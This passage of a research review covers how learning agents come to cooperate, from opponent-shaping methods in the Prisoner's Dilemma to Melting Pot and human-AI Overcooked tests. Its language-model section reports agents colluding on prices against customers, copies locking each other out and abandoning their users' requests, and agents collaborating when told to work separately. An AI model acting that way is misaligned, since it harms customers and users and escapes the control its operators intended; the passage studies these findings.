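In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), Foerster, Chen and colleagues objected that earlier methods, such as Lerer and Peysakhovich's, wrote reciprocity directly into the algorithm. They wanted self-interested agents to discover reciprocity, so they changed how the agents learn.

Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the two agents' policy parameters, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected returns. An ordinary, or *naive*, learner treats $\theta_2$ as fixed and adjusts $\theta_1$ to increase $V_1$. A learner using opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA, instead considers what its return will be after the co-player has taken one naive learning step. Its update is

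$$\Delta\theta_1 = \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1\big)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$$

where $\delta$ and $\eta$ are the sizes of the two agents' learning steps. The first term is the naive update. In the second, $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ measures how changes in the co-player's policy would affect the agent's return, and $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$ measures how the agent's own policy affects the direction in which the co-player learns. Together they move the agent towards behaviour that teaches the co-player to do what benefits the agent.

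The earlier calculation shows why this can lead to reciprocity. Let $r$ be how much more likely the agent is to cooperate after the co-player has cooperated than after it has defected. The co-player's gain from cooperating is $3.6r - 2$, and its cooperation is worth 4 to the agent. Because the co-player's gain rises with $r$, the extra term pushes $r$ up even at the start of training, when the naive term pushes the agent towards defecting in every situation. Once $r$ exceeds 0.56, the co-player's gain is positive, so its own learning moves it towards cooperation.

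Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA with policies that saw only the previous round. The average payoffs per round, converted to the scale used here, were:

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Naive and LOLA | 0.92 | 1.44 |
| LOLA and LOLA | 1.92 | 1.92 |

Two naive learners ended close to mutual defection, which gives a reward of 0, while two LOLA learners ended close to mutual cooperation, which gives a reward of 2. Over 50 training runs in a related test, LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time and naive agents 20.8%. Since both kinds of agent had the same memory, these results are strong evidence that the learning rule can determine whether agents cooperate.

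In the same coin-collecting game that Lerer and Peysakhovich used, naive learners took coins of either colour, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. The share fell to about 60% when the agents had to estimate each other's policies from behaviour.

LOLA contains no scripted retaliation, and each agent still maximises its own return. But LOLA's designers assumed that co-players learn naively. The update also requires information about the co-player's rewards and, in the main version, its exact policy parameters. *COLA* (2022) points out that the assumption is false when two LOLA agents meet. Each tries to shape the other's learning without accounting for the other doing the same, which earlier researchers had called "arrogant" behaviour. *LOQA* (2024) lists several attempted repairs, including one that makes the agents' assumptions consistent and one that blends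 LOLA with a more stable rule.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) found that LOLA agents cooperated when they anticipated a few learning steps but earned little when they anticipated many, because each then tried to extort the other.

*Extortion* here means making cooperation worthwhile for the co-player while keeping most of the benefit. For example, an agent might cooperate with probability 0.6 after the co-player cooperates and never after it defects. Because 0.6 is just above the threshold of 0.56, the co-player still does best by always cooperating, but it earns only 0.4 per round while the extorting agent earns 2.8. If two such agents meet, cooperation between them soon dies out. However, each responds to cooperation strongly enough that the other would earn more by cooperating, so further learning can move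 both towards full cooperation.

### Watching a co-player learn

Meulemans and colleagues also developed a method that lets agents observe how a co-player learns instead of assuming how it does. The learning-aware agent plays a series of games against the same co-player and keeps its recurrent state throughout. A naive co-player observes only the current game and updates its policy between games, so the learning-aware agent can detect changes in the co-player's behaviour.

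Training then has to credit actions for their effects on later games. A naive learner updates its policy from a batch of games played in parallel, so an action in one game slightly changes how the learner will later play in all of them. The method therefore credits each action with the average later return across the batch. When Meulemans and colleagues used a simpler method that ignored the other games in the batch, the learning-aware agents ended up defecting.

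With the full method, learning-aware agents extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other, without being told which kind of co-player they faced. They did so only after training in a group with both kinds of agent. A group of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. Its members did not update their policies during a series of games, so none could observe its own behaviour affecting how another agent learned.

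In a two-player version of Clean Up, the mixed group also did better than groups trained with earlier methods. Its learning-aware agents earned more when they played each other, divided the cleaning more evenly and used the beam less.

This remedy depends on memory across games, which is consistent with the memory view, but the groups that failed had the same memory. The games also followed one another without a break, so an agent never had to recognise a former partner after meeting others.

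### Working out what kind of co-player one has

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained cooperation between agents that carried no memory from one game to the next. Each agent used a recurrent network that processed the whole history of a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In training, each agent played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy was defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Agents had to work out from the co-player's behaviour which kind they faced.

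Agents trained in this way learned to cooperate with each other under two algorithms. One was advantage actor-critic, a standard method. The other was new, and trained the network to predict how a game would unfold so that the agent could simulate the next 15 rounds before choosing an action.

When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies from training, the agents learned to defect. They also defected when they were told at the start of each game whether their co-player was another learner or a fixed strategy and, if it was fixed, its exact probabilities. On the memory view, agents cooperate better when they can tell co-players apart, so this second result is surprising. Weis and colleagues explain that an informed agent doesn't need to infer anything from its co-player's behaviour, so it never learns to adapt during the game, and the co-player gains nothing by trying to influence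 it. But the information did not identify individual learners or describe their past conduct, so the result doesn't show that recognising a former partner would harm cooperation.

Weis and colleagues tested their explanation by training agents in stages. Agents trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify a strategy and adapt to it within a game. The researchers then froze one of these adaptive agents and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. With the standard algorithm, the new agent earned about 2.5 per round on the scale used here, more than the 2 from mutual cooperation. Finally, they trained two extorting agents against each other. Both became more cooperative, but with the standard algorithm some of these pairs later collapsed into defection.

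The designers chose the range of fixed strategies and how often agents met them, but they did not change the rewards, script any retaliation or tell the agents how their co-players learned. Some of the fixed strategies respond to what an agent does, which untrained learners do not. Weis and colleagues tested the method only on the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma.

### When valuing the future stabilises cooperation

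These methods aim to get agents out of defection. A separate question is whether ordinary learners would keep cooperating once they had started. In September 2026, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derived conditions for this. Suppose cooperating costs an agent $c$ and gives its co-player $b$, and each agent sees what both did in the previous round. Mutual cooperation can then be stable in two forms:

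$$\text{grim trigger if } \gamma > \frac{c}{b}, \qquad \text{win-stay, lose-shift if } \gamma > \frac{c}{b-c}$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, $b = 4$ and $c = 2$. Grim trigger needs a discount factor $\gamma$ above 0.5, as calculated earlier. Win-stay, lose-shift would need $\gamma$ above 1, which is impossible. An agent that defects against this strategy gets 4 and then 0 before cooperation resumes, while cooperating in both rounds gives $2 + 2\gamma$, which is less than 4.

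Tit-for-tat is not stable under either condition. If an agent facing tit-for-tat gives enough weight to future rewards, it learns to cooperate every time and loses its own tendency to retaliate.

Geng and colleagues also simulated Q-learners that moved from permanent defection to win-stay, lose-shift, with $b = 5$, $c = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.999. This is evidence against a strong version of the view, since the learners used an ordinary learning rule and remembered only one round. They escaped defection because each update used a finite sample of experience, and chance variation in the samples sometimes pushed their estimates towards cooperation. In a separate Stag Hunt experiment, smaller samples led to faster escapes. The payoffs in the first simulation were also favourable, since by the calculation at the start of this section, cooperation would be worthwhile if it raised the co-player's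 chance of cooperating by just over 0.2.

In their analysis, apparent cooperation can result from biased estimates alone. Q-learners that start with optimistic estimates and rarely explore can cooperate most of the time even in a one-round game, where defecting always gives a higher reward. With $b = 4$ and $c = 2$, this is possible if they choose at random less than about 29% of the time, and the effect disappears with more exploration.

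### Whether memory is necessary or sufficient

Memory is not sufficient. In three of the experiments, agents with the same amount of memory cooperated or defected depending on how they learned or whom they trained with:

| What agents could remember | Defected | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| The previous round | Naive learners | LOLA learners |
| One game of 100 rounds | Trained only with other learners | Also trained with varied fixed strategies |
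| A series of games | Trained only with learning-aware agents | Also trained with naive learners |

Agents also don't always need to remember what their co-players did. In another of Geng and colleagues' simulations, agents saw only whether their shared environment was productive or degraded. Any defection degraded it, and mutual cooperation restored it. Cooperating cost 1 and gave the co-player 5 in the productive state but only 2 in the degraded one. Agents learned to cooperate in both states, a strategy that is stable here if the discount factor is above one third. The environment preserved the effects of past behaviour, so agents didn't have to remember it. An ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has no such environment, so agents need some memory to make cooperation worthwhile, but one round can be enough.

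The learning rule is not always the obstacle either. Ordinary learners cooperated with tit-for-tat and with the two switching agents. In Weis and colleagues' experiment, they also cooperated with each other after training with varied partners. They had difficulty mainly when their training partners did not respond to them.

In all these experiments, agents played with one partner at a time, without interruption, so they had little use for episodic memory. Even with many partners, a store of past encounters would initially have the same problem as a longer history. Until co-players treat an agent differently because of what they retrieve about it, the agent still loses 2 each time it cooperates and gets nothing back.

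## Whether cooperation survives when the shared reward is removed

Sharing rewards gets agents past this initial loss, because cooperating can then increase an agent's reward whatever the co-player does. But agents trained this way may have learned only to do what the modified reward encourages. One test is to stop sharing rewards and see whether the agents still cooperate.

Once a trained agent's weights are fixed, removing the shared reward can change its behavior only if it can observe the removal. Most agents cannot observe how their rewards are calculated, so their continued cooperation means little as a test. Baker's 2020 study avoids this problem by showing each agent how much reward it shares with the others.

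### Sharing that changes from game to game

Baker's method is called *randomised uncertain social preferences*. Before each training game, it divides the agents at random into groups, some of which may have only one member. It then draws a matrix $M$, in which each row gives the weights that one agent puts on everyone's rewards. Weights between members of different groups are 0. Within a group, each weight is a random number between 0 and 1, and the method then rescales every row so that it adds up to 1. With three agents, the result might be

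$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the first agent defects while the second cooperates, so their own rewards are 4 and −2. The first agent then trains on $0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times (-2) = 1.6$, and the second on $0.3 \times 4 + 0.7 \times (-2) = -0.2$. The third agent is alone in its group, so it trains on its own reward.

Agents share rewards in half of their two-player training games. When they do, an agent's weight on its co-player exceeds the threshold of one third in three cases out of four, so unconditional cooperation is in its interest in three eighths of all these games. In the rest, it does best to defect unless its co-player responds to its actions.

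Agents see these weights only through random noise. Agent $k$ observes

$$\tilde{M}^{k}_{ij} = M_{ij} + \sigma^{k}_{ij}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a draw from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma^{k}_{ij}$ sets the amount of noise. The method draws $\sigma^{k}_{ij}$ between 0 and a maximum, separately for every agent and every relationship, and tells the agent its value. One agent may therefore know for certain that it shares nothing with its co-player, while the co-player sees a weight of 0.4 and knows that this could easily be wrong.

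An agent in the second position has to judge from another agent's behaviour whether it is a friend or a rival. Baker hypothesised that such agents would learn to respond to how others treat them. Early in training, ordinary learners lack co-players whose behaviour depends on their own, and these agents would fill that role.

For the tests, Baker set every agent's weight on its own reward to 1 and all other weights to 0, and removed the noise. The agents were then playing the original selfish game and could see that they were. They could encounter this game in training, so it was not completely unfamiliar.

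### Reciprocity between two agents

Baker trained agents on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with 10 independent runs for each version of the method. Agents trained only on their own rewards ended up always defecting. Agents trained with random sharing learned to cooperate with copies of themselves even when rewards were no longer shared, and they learned this sooner when the maximum noise was higher. They also defected more against a script that always defects than against one that always cooperates. This reciprocity was more stable when training included some noise.

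Baker then varied how evenly group members shared their rewards, from the random weights described above to almost exactly equal weights for everyone in the group, which is how most experiments reward a team. With equal sharing and no noise, reciprocity never emerged. This is probably because two agents then know whether they share everything equally, in which case cooperating is always worthwhile, or share nothing, so neither needs to watch what the other does. Agents trained with a fixed team reward can therefore learn to cooperate without learning when to stop.

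The noise also had to differ between the agents. Agents with the same level of uncertainty converged on defection when both saw the same noisy weights. When each saw a separate noisy reading of the weights, they cooperated with each other but often kept cooperating with the script that always defected.

Agents also had to train against past versions of themselves. In each training game, every agent had a 10% chance of being replaced by a version of itself from earlier in training. Without this, reciprocity was much less stable. Past versions behave in ways the current one no longer does, so an agent that meets them has more incentive to track how its co-player is acting. Weis and colleagues later found that a mixture of fixed strategies had a similar effect.

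A NeurIPS referee for Baker's paper asked why the agents cooperate in the selfish game, when they might have learned that a selfish co-player will defect and that they should too. One plausible answer is that in many training games both agents were selfish but only one knew it. The other might return cooperation, so the agent that knew could gain by cooperating. An agent in the test knows that it shares no reward, but it cannot see how certain its co-player is of this.

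If this is right, some of the cooperation depends on the agents being uncertain. Consistent with this, Baker reports that in most of the environments, agents generally did better in the selfish game when he told them their information was highly uncertain, even though it was accurate. He presents this as an anecdote, not a controlled result.

The experiment removed the shared rewards only in the tests. During training, the agents kept returning to games with shared rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether their reciprocity would survive a long period of further training on selfish rewards alone. According to the calculation in the previous section, that should depend on whether their co-players kept responding.

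### Reputation among three agents

For three agents taking turns at the Prisoner's Dilemma, Baker doubled the average game length to 20 rounds. He also increased the number of steps over which training could adjust what the network stored in memory, from 5 to 20, so that an agent could learn to use something it had seen many rounds before.

In the first of the two tests described earlier, the agent watches a scripted player and meets it only in the last round. Agents trained with random sharing and noise usually treated the scripted player the way it had treated others. Selfish agents and agents trained with random sharing but no noise never learned to do this.

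The second test measures whether an agent stays loyal to a partner it has played with, after watching that partner play a constant defector. In some runs, agents cooperated with the old partner up to 60% more than with the defector, though their loyalty was far from perfect. They learned this only when training included both noise and a large share of games against past versions of the agents. The 10% share used elsewhere was not enough for a reliable result.

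The referee also asked how far this was evidence of indirect reciprocity. The concern is reasonable, because the agent has played with its old partner and could be returning that partner's cooperation directly. Only its treatment of the defector must come from watching others. The first test gives clearer evidence, because the tested agent has never played the script before.

In both tests, the agents tracked reputation in their recurrent state, without an episodic store. Baker had not built in any way of recording reputations, so the network learned what to keep. But these reputations lasted only one game of about 20 rounds among three players, because the agents' name tags changed with every game.

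### Forming a team when there are no teams

Baker next tested whether agents could form lasting partnerships. In *Prisoner's Buddy*, five agents each choose another agent or sit out. If two agents choose each other, each earns 2. An agent whose choice is not returned loses 2, while the agent it chose gains 1. Sitting out earns nothing.

Once two agents have paired up, each has a reason to leave for someone else. Suppose Alice and Bob are partners, and Eve chooses Alice. If Alice switches to Eve while Bob still chooses Alice, she earns 2 from Eve and 1 from Bob, who loses 2. She would have earned only 2 by staying with Bob. But if all the agents keep switching, none of them has a dependable partner.

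Selfish learners formed no pairs and averaged a reward of 0. Agents trained with random sharing formed pairs that often lasted for most of the game, and higher noise made these pairs more stable. Dividing agents into separate groups during training also made the pairs more stable. When Baker instead made every agent share some reward with every other, the pairs were less stable, perhaps because the agents had less practice at treating some co-players as partners and the rest as outsiders.

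*Oasis* poses a similar problem in a simulated physical world. Three agents begin with 20 units of health and lose one per step. A single food source restores between 2.1 and 2.7 units per step, which is enough for two agents but not for three. Agents can attack each other, and each attack removes 5 units of health. An agent earns 1 point of reward for each step it is alive. If it dies, it loses 100 points and stays out of play for 100 steps. Two agents do best by keeping the third away from the food, but either can later turn on the other and ally with the third.

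Among selfish agents, deaths were spread fairly evenly, with the agent that died most often accounting for little more than a third. Among agents trained with random sharing and high uncertainty, one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in a game, which suggests the other two had formed a coalition. Baker also reports that these agents earned more reward and died less often overall.

The evidence from Oasis is weaker than the evidence from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents trained from the start in fixed teams of two against one controlled the food more consistently, so the coalitions that formed on their own were still imperfect. Forming them also took a lot of computation. A thousand training iterations took about 3.8 million episodes, and a run occupied 8 graphics processors and 2,000 ordinary processors for about half a day. The conference chair who summarized the reviews of Baker's paper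 thought that rewards and deaths looked about the same in every version of the experiment. Two agents that repeatedly starve a third are cooperating with each other, but it is odd to count the outcome as cooperation.

Two of the four referees considered the paper ground-breaking, and the other two did not think it was ready to publish. Their main complaints were that it had little theory, compared the method only with selfish learners, and tried only one set of payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The method also worked in Cleanup and Harvest, where it earned about as much for the group as earlier methods did. Noise did not matter in those two games, and nobody has explained why it should be crucial only in some dilemmas.

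Despite these limits, the two-player result shows that agents trained with shared rewards can cooperate without them, provided the sharing varies during training and the agents are unsure of it.

### Language-model agents on a shared project

Agents built on language models start with far more knowledge than Baker's agents had, and they can talk, make agreements and explain their decisions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes how several versions of Claude behaved when they had to share a forum, a codebase or a market. Anthropic compared finished models without varying their training, so the experiments cannot isolate the effect of a shared reward, but they do test whether capable agents cooperate by default.

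In the forum experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and all had the same instructions. They could post messages, review each other's findings and choose where to look. A separate agent judged whether each finding was new and valid. The agents built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. With the model Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws while producing 27 million tokens, the units of text in which language models write. Independent agents found 21 flaws while producing 6.5 million tokens.

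That comparison favors the group, because the independent agents were told to search only the core parts of each project. Within those parts, the two approaches found about the same number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws appeared in both lists, so the group did find flaws that the independent agents missed. But its members hardly depended on one another, since an agent that overlooked a flaw did not harm the others' work.

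To make agents depend on each other, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. Agents proposed changes to the shared code, which the group had to merge into the main version. The researchers tried instructions that told the agents to form teams, specified what the teams should be, or put one agent in charge. The choice of instructions made little difference, and the games were bad in every case.

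Results varied much more between models than between instructions. In groups of 80 agents, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 proposals but merged few of them, often because the proposals conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because the agents avoided each other's work, with each agent writing nearly all the code in its own files. The number of merged changes alone therefore doesn't distinguish cooperation from avoidance. Only Sonnet 5 both merged most of its changes and regularly worked on files that other agents had written.

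Agents can fail to pool what they know even when they have a common goal. In another test, groups of four chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that everyone knew favoured the worse option, but facts that only one member knew would have shown that the other was better. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups had no conflict of interest for a shared reward to remove.

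### Separate profits and clashing instructions

Sellers in the market experiment cooperated without any shared reward, at the expense of their customers. There were three to eight sellers with identical costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they could message each other privately, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed the private channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

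Yet in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time. Anthropic connects both results to the agents' similarity. Copies of one model in similar situations tend to make the same choice, so they can easily reach an agreement and can also all break it together. Similarity makes their choices more uniform but doesn't determine whether they cooperate.

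In the hardest test, three copies of a model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed, and only one version could be used. Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model, with each run lasting up to four hours. With every model, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to interfere with each other's work.

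The outcome depended on the model. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent forcing the others out or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out and then restored their access. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare the speed of their versions and adopt the fastest, and the losers gave up what their own users had asked for. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, had privately reasoned that such a contest would favor it.

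Anthropic concludes that cooperation does not follow automatically from greater intelligence or from training each agent individually to behave well. It attributes this partly to the agents having no reputation to lose. The differences between models show that something in how developers build them affects cooperation, but the experiments cannot show what it is.

### Two explanations for helping at one's own expense

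OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents meant to work separately collaborated, which the company attributes to generalisation from multi-agent training. This collaboration was unwanted, whereas Baker hoped that cooperation would outlast the shared reward.

Suppose an agent gives up some of its own score to help others when the developers score each agent separately. One hypothesis is that it learned to do so from group rewards in training. Imagine five agents that each work on a problem, and that each receive a reward equal to the total number of correct answers. One of them has a 40% chance of solving its own problem. If it abandons that problem and shares what it has found, each of the other four becomes 15 percentage points more likely to succeed. The expected total changes by

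$$-0.4 + 4 \times 0.15 = +0.2$$

so training reinforces the decision to help. With separate rewards, the same decision would cost the agent 0.4 and bring it nothing. After enough training on the group reward, the agent may keep helping in a setting with separate scores, because its weights store the habit and not the reason for it.

The hypothesis requires each agent to have had a score of its own to give up. In many systems, a coordinating agent hands out pieces of a task and combines the results. A subordinate agent that never submits an answer has no such score, so this sort of training would not teach it to weigh its own score against the group's.

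A rival explanation is that this arrangement only teaches agents to follow instructions. If developers reward subordinate agents for the coordinator's success, the agents may do best by simply carrying out whatever instructions they see, since working out how each piece serves the whole would take effort and might not improve the result. Such an agent could later treat another agent's message as an assignment and drop its own task. It would look altruistic without having considered whether anyone benefited.

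OpenAI's attribution does not show which explanation is correct, because both involve generalisation from multi-agent training. Neither explanation necessarily applies to every model. When Epoch AI published *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), companies still often used prompts to fix agents' roles. Epoch AI predicted that they would increasingly train models to coordinate instead. Companies that have done this use different methods. Kimi K2.5's developers, for example, trained only the coordinator and left the subordinate agents' weights unchanged.

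### Evidence from a model trained on one collective reward

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to Baker's test with a language model. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents, all with the same weights. One agent acted as chief executive and could hire the others as specialists. Each agent was credited with the team's total reward, with no estimate of its own contribution. Over 200 training steps, the agents began to reason more about each other and offer more help.

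When a team shares its reward, an agent gives up little by helping a teammate, since it shares in the result. Zarov and colleagues therefore had the model play separate games at different stages of training. Cooperation held up where the rules enforced it or where it was rewarded within the game, but declined during training where it depended on trust. In one game, eight players could each take a guaranteed 4 tokens or join a hunt that succeeded only if at least six took part. After the first round failed with four hunters, agents near the end of training chose the guaranteed tokens. In their written reasoning, they cited the risk that others would not join and expressed no wish to take advantage of them.

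A game about self-sacrifice is more directly relevant to the group-reward hypothesis. A fictional crew had too little air for everyone, and some had to leave so that the rest could survive. They drew lots to decide who would leave, but the result was not binding. In two runs at the end of training, the whole crew died because the members chosen by lot waited for the group to decide, and the group left the decision to them. This had not happened in any run at an earlier stage of training.

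This appears to count against the idea that a group reward produces a general willingness to sacrifice oneself. It also counts slightly against the rival explanation, since certain agents were instructed by lot to go. But the lottery was explicitly non-binding, and a fictional game about survival differs greatly from the tasks on which the team trained. Zarov and colleagues also had too little computing power to train a comparable single agent on the same tasks. Without that comparison, neither the increase in offers of help nor the decline in trust can be attributed to the collective reward.

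Language models may also tend somewhat towards sacrifice for other reasons. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) found that agents facing a social dilemma divided into egoists and altruists, and that some altruistic moves lowered the agent's own payoff. The division persisted whatever the prompt, so the paper treats it as a property of the models. That property could come from human writing, later training, or both.

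### What would decide between them

The two explanations predict different responses to the same situation. If group reward is responsible, an agent should help when it expects the benefit to others to outweigh its own loss, even if nobody asks. If the agent is following instructions, it should help when a message tells it to, even if the help is nearly useless. An experiment could vary the benefit and the request independently:

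| | Another agent asks for help | Nobody asks |
|---|---|---|
| **Helping benefits the group greatly** | Both predict help | Only group reward predicts help |
| **Helping benefits the group very little** | Only instruction-following predicts help | Neither predicts help |

A test of cooperation must require agents to give up something of their own to help others. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) found that much of the favouritism reported among language-model agents comes from tasks where agents lose nothing by being generous. Typically, an agent divides ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider and can keep none for itself, so its choice doesn't show whether it would give up any points of its own.

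Two further conditions follow from the experiments with simpler agents. The helper should know that it will not meet the others again, or it might be helping in the hope of being helped later. It should also know that its score is separate, as Baker's agents did in the selfish game. An agent that wrongly believes it still shares a reward may just be trying to maximise that reward.

Testing finished models in this way would show what they respond to, but not where the tendency came from. To find its origin, researchers would have to train copies of one starting model on the same tasks with the same amount of computing. They would reward one copy for its own results, another for the group's total, and a third, working as a subordinate, for the coordinator's result. If all three were later scored separately and only the second helped without being asked, that would strongly support the group-reward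 hypothesis. If, in addition, the third gave up its own score to follow useless requests, both explanations could be right about different kinds of training.

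## Whether cooperation survives new partners and changed environments

Cooperation that continues after a shared reward is removed may still depend on the partners an agent trained with. In most experiments so far, agents played with copies of themselves or with others from the same training run. A high score shows that these agents work well together, but they may have developed habits that no outside agent shares.

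Suppose two agents walk towards each other in a corridor. Each earns 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they collide. The two conventions are equally good, and chance events early in training decide which one an agent learns. Either way, it then scores 1 with its own copy. Now suppose researchers repeat the training many times, changing only the *random seed*, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance events. If half the runs settle on each side, two agents from randomly chosen runs both keep left a quarter of the time and both keep right a quarter of the time. Their average score is

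$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$$

*Cross-play* tests agents with partners from separate training runs. If a pair scores 1 when their conventions match and 0 otherwise, ten equally common conventions would give an average cross-play score of 0.1, while the self-play score would still be 1. These agents have no conflict of interest, so greed and fear do not cause the failure. Du and colleagues point out that in mixed-motive games, a stranger may also have different goals. An agent then has to return a like-minded partner's cooperation without letting others exploit it.

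### Melting Pot

Melting Pot, a DeepMind test suite from July 2021, tests trained agents with co-players they have never met. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes 21 games for 2 to 16 players and more than 80 test scenarios. Researchers train a *focal population* on one of the games. A scenario then mixes these agents with a *background population* of bots that DeepMind trained separately. The score is the focal agents' average return. Their weights stay fixed during the test, but they can still use their recurrent state.

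DeepMind rewarded the bots for particular behaviours and combined these behaviours with simple scripts. In Clean Up, for example, one bot cleans only while other players are cleaning. In some scenarios the focal agents are the majority and have to keep cooperating despite a few outsiders. In others they are the minority and have to fit in with the bots' conventions. A third kind of scenario has no bots, and copies of a single focal agent fill every position.

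The test draws each focal player independently, which penalises a fixed division of labour. In the inequity-aversion experiment of Hughes and colleagues, two of five guilty agents did most of the cleaning. Five random draws from such a group would include neither of them about 8% of the time ($0.6^5$). If copies of one randomly chosen agent filled every position, the group would have neither main cleaner 60% of the time.

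Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms, rewarding some for their own return and others for the group's. When tested with unfamiliar bots, the agents trained on the group's reward did worse overall. In Stag Hunt, for example, two of the algorithms produced similar self-play scores with either reward, but the group-reward agents scored closer to random play in the test scenarios. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. The exception was Clean Up, which only group-reward agents learned to play significantly better than at random. The bots also generally earned more when they played with group-reward agents.

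*Melting Pot 2.0*, an expanded version released in November 2022, assumes that agents already know the physical setting, so the suite tests how they cope with new partners but not with new maps.

### The public contest

A public contest in 2023 used four of the games, including Clean Up and an eight-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which had 51 new scenarios. Eight teams beat the best earlier results.

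The winning team wrote separate rules for each game by hand. Its programs could tell their teammates from the bots, avoid rivals' beams and plan routes with a standard search algorithm. Several other successful teams used reinforcement learning. The top two teams did very well in a few games and badly in others.

High-scoring entries often left the bots badly off. In one scenario, two focal agents killed the only bot and then shared the territory. The scoring encouraged this because it counted only the focal agents' returns. Trivedi and colleagues found the problem especially severe among hand-written entries.

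Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the results using labels for what each scenario required, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. They modelled an entry's expected score in scenario $i$ as

$$\Lambda_i = \prod_j \big[(1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho + \delta_{ij}\,\theta_j\big]$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if the scenario requires ability $j$ and 0 otherwise. The entry's strength in that ability is $\theta_j$, and $\rho$ measures how well it does when the ability isn't required. The top entries had higher values of $\rho$, while some lower-scoring ones had higher estimates for reciprocity and for following conventions. Few scenarios required some of the abilities, so those estimates are uncertain. Still, winning the contest was evidently not good evidence of being cooperative.

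In 2024, Trivedi and colleagues called Melting Pot an unsolved problem, with room for improvement in most scenarios. The next contest used language-model agents instead, and *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports its results.

### Cooking with people

In many applications, the new partners that matter most are people. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested agents with human partners in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both cooks 20 points, so they have no conflict of interest.

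By 2019, self-play had produced agents that beat experts at competitive games. In those games an opponent's mistake helps the agent, but in cooperative games a partner's mistake hurts it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent expects 3 points against a perfect opponent and gets 7 when the opponent errs. In a matching cooperative game, it expects 8 points with a perfect partner and gets 1 when the partner errs.

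Carroll and colleagues compared agents trained by self-play or in a population with agents trained alongside a simple model of human play, built from about 16 recorded games per kitchen. They then paired each of 60 people with one type of agent. The agents trained with the human model scored higher in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two.

Self-play agents had rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, so an agent might wait at that pot while its human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually acted as if everyone would move in the same direction for a given task, and kept colliding with people until the person gave way.

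Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that the human model had helped only by exposing agents to more varied situations. But Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that failures with new partners came largely from agents reaching situations their training had not covered. They concluded that the original game was unsuitable for testing coordination with new partners, and built a version with chance events and information that only one player can see. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) adds that the five standard kitchens allow only one recipe, so an agent never has to work out what its partner is cooking.

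The most recent results, from November 2026, are better. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a population of self-play agents on many computer-generated kitchens. They then trained a new agent with these partners across the same range of kitchens, and also trained it to predict what would happen next. In games with 73 people in two kitchens it had not trained on, this agent scored higher than agents trained by five earlier methods. Four of those methods trained agents separately for each standard kitchen, and these agents failed in 100 newly generated kitchens.

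A simpler task in the same study separates the effects of new partners and new maps. Two agents earned a reward only if they went to the same one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions did well when only the positions were new. When the partner was new too, they earned about half as much as agents trained with varied partners, so varied maps alone did not stop agents from forming private conventions.

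### Payoffs that change during training

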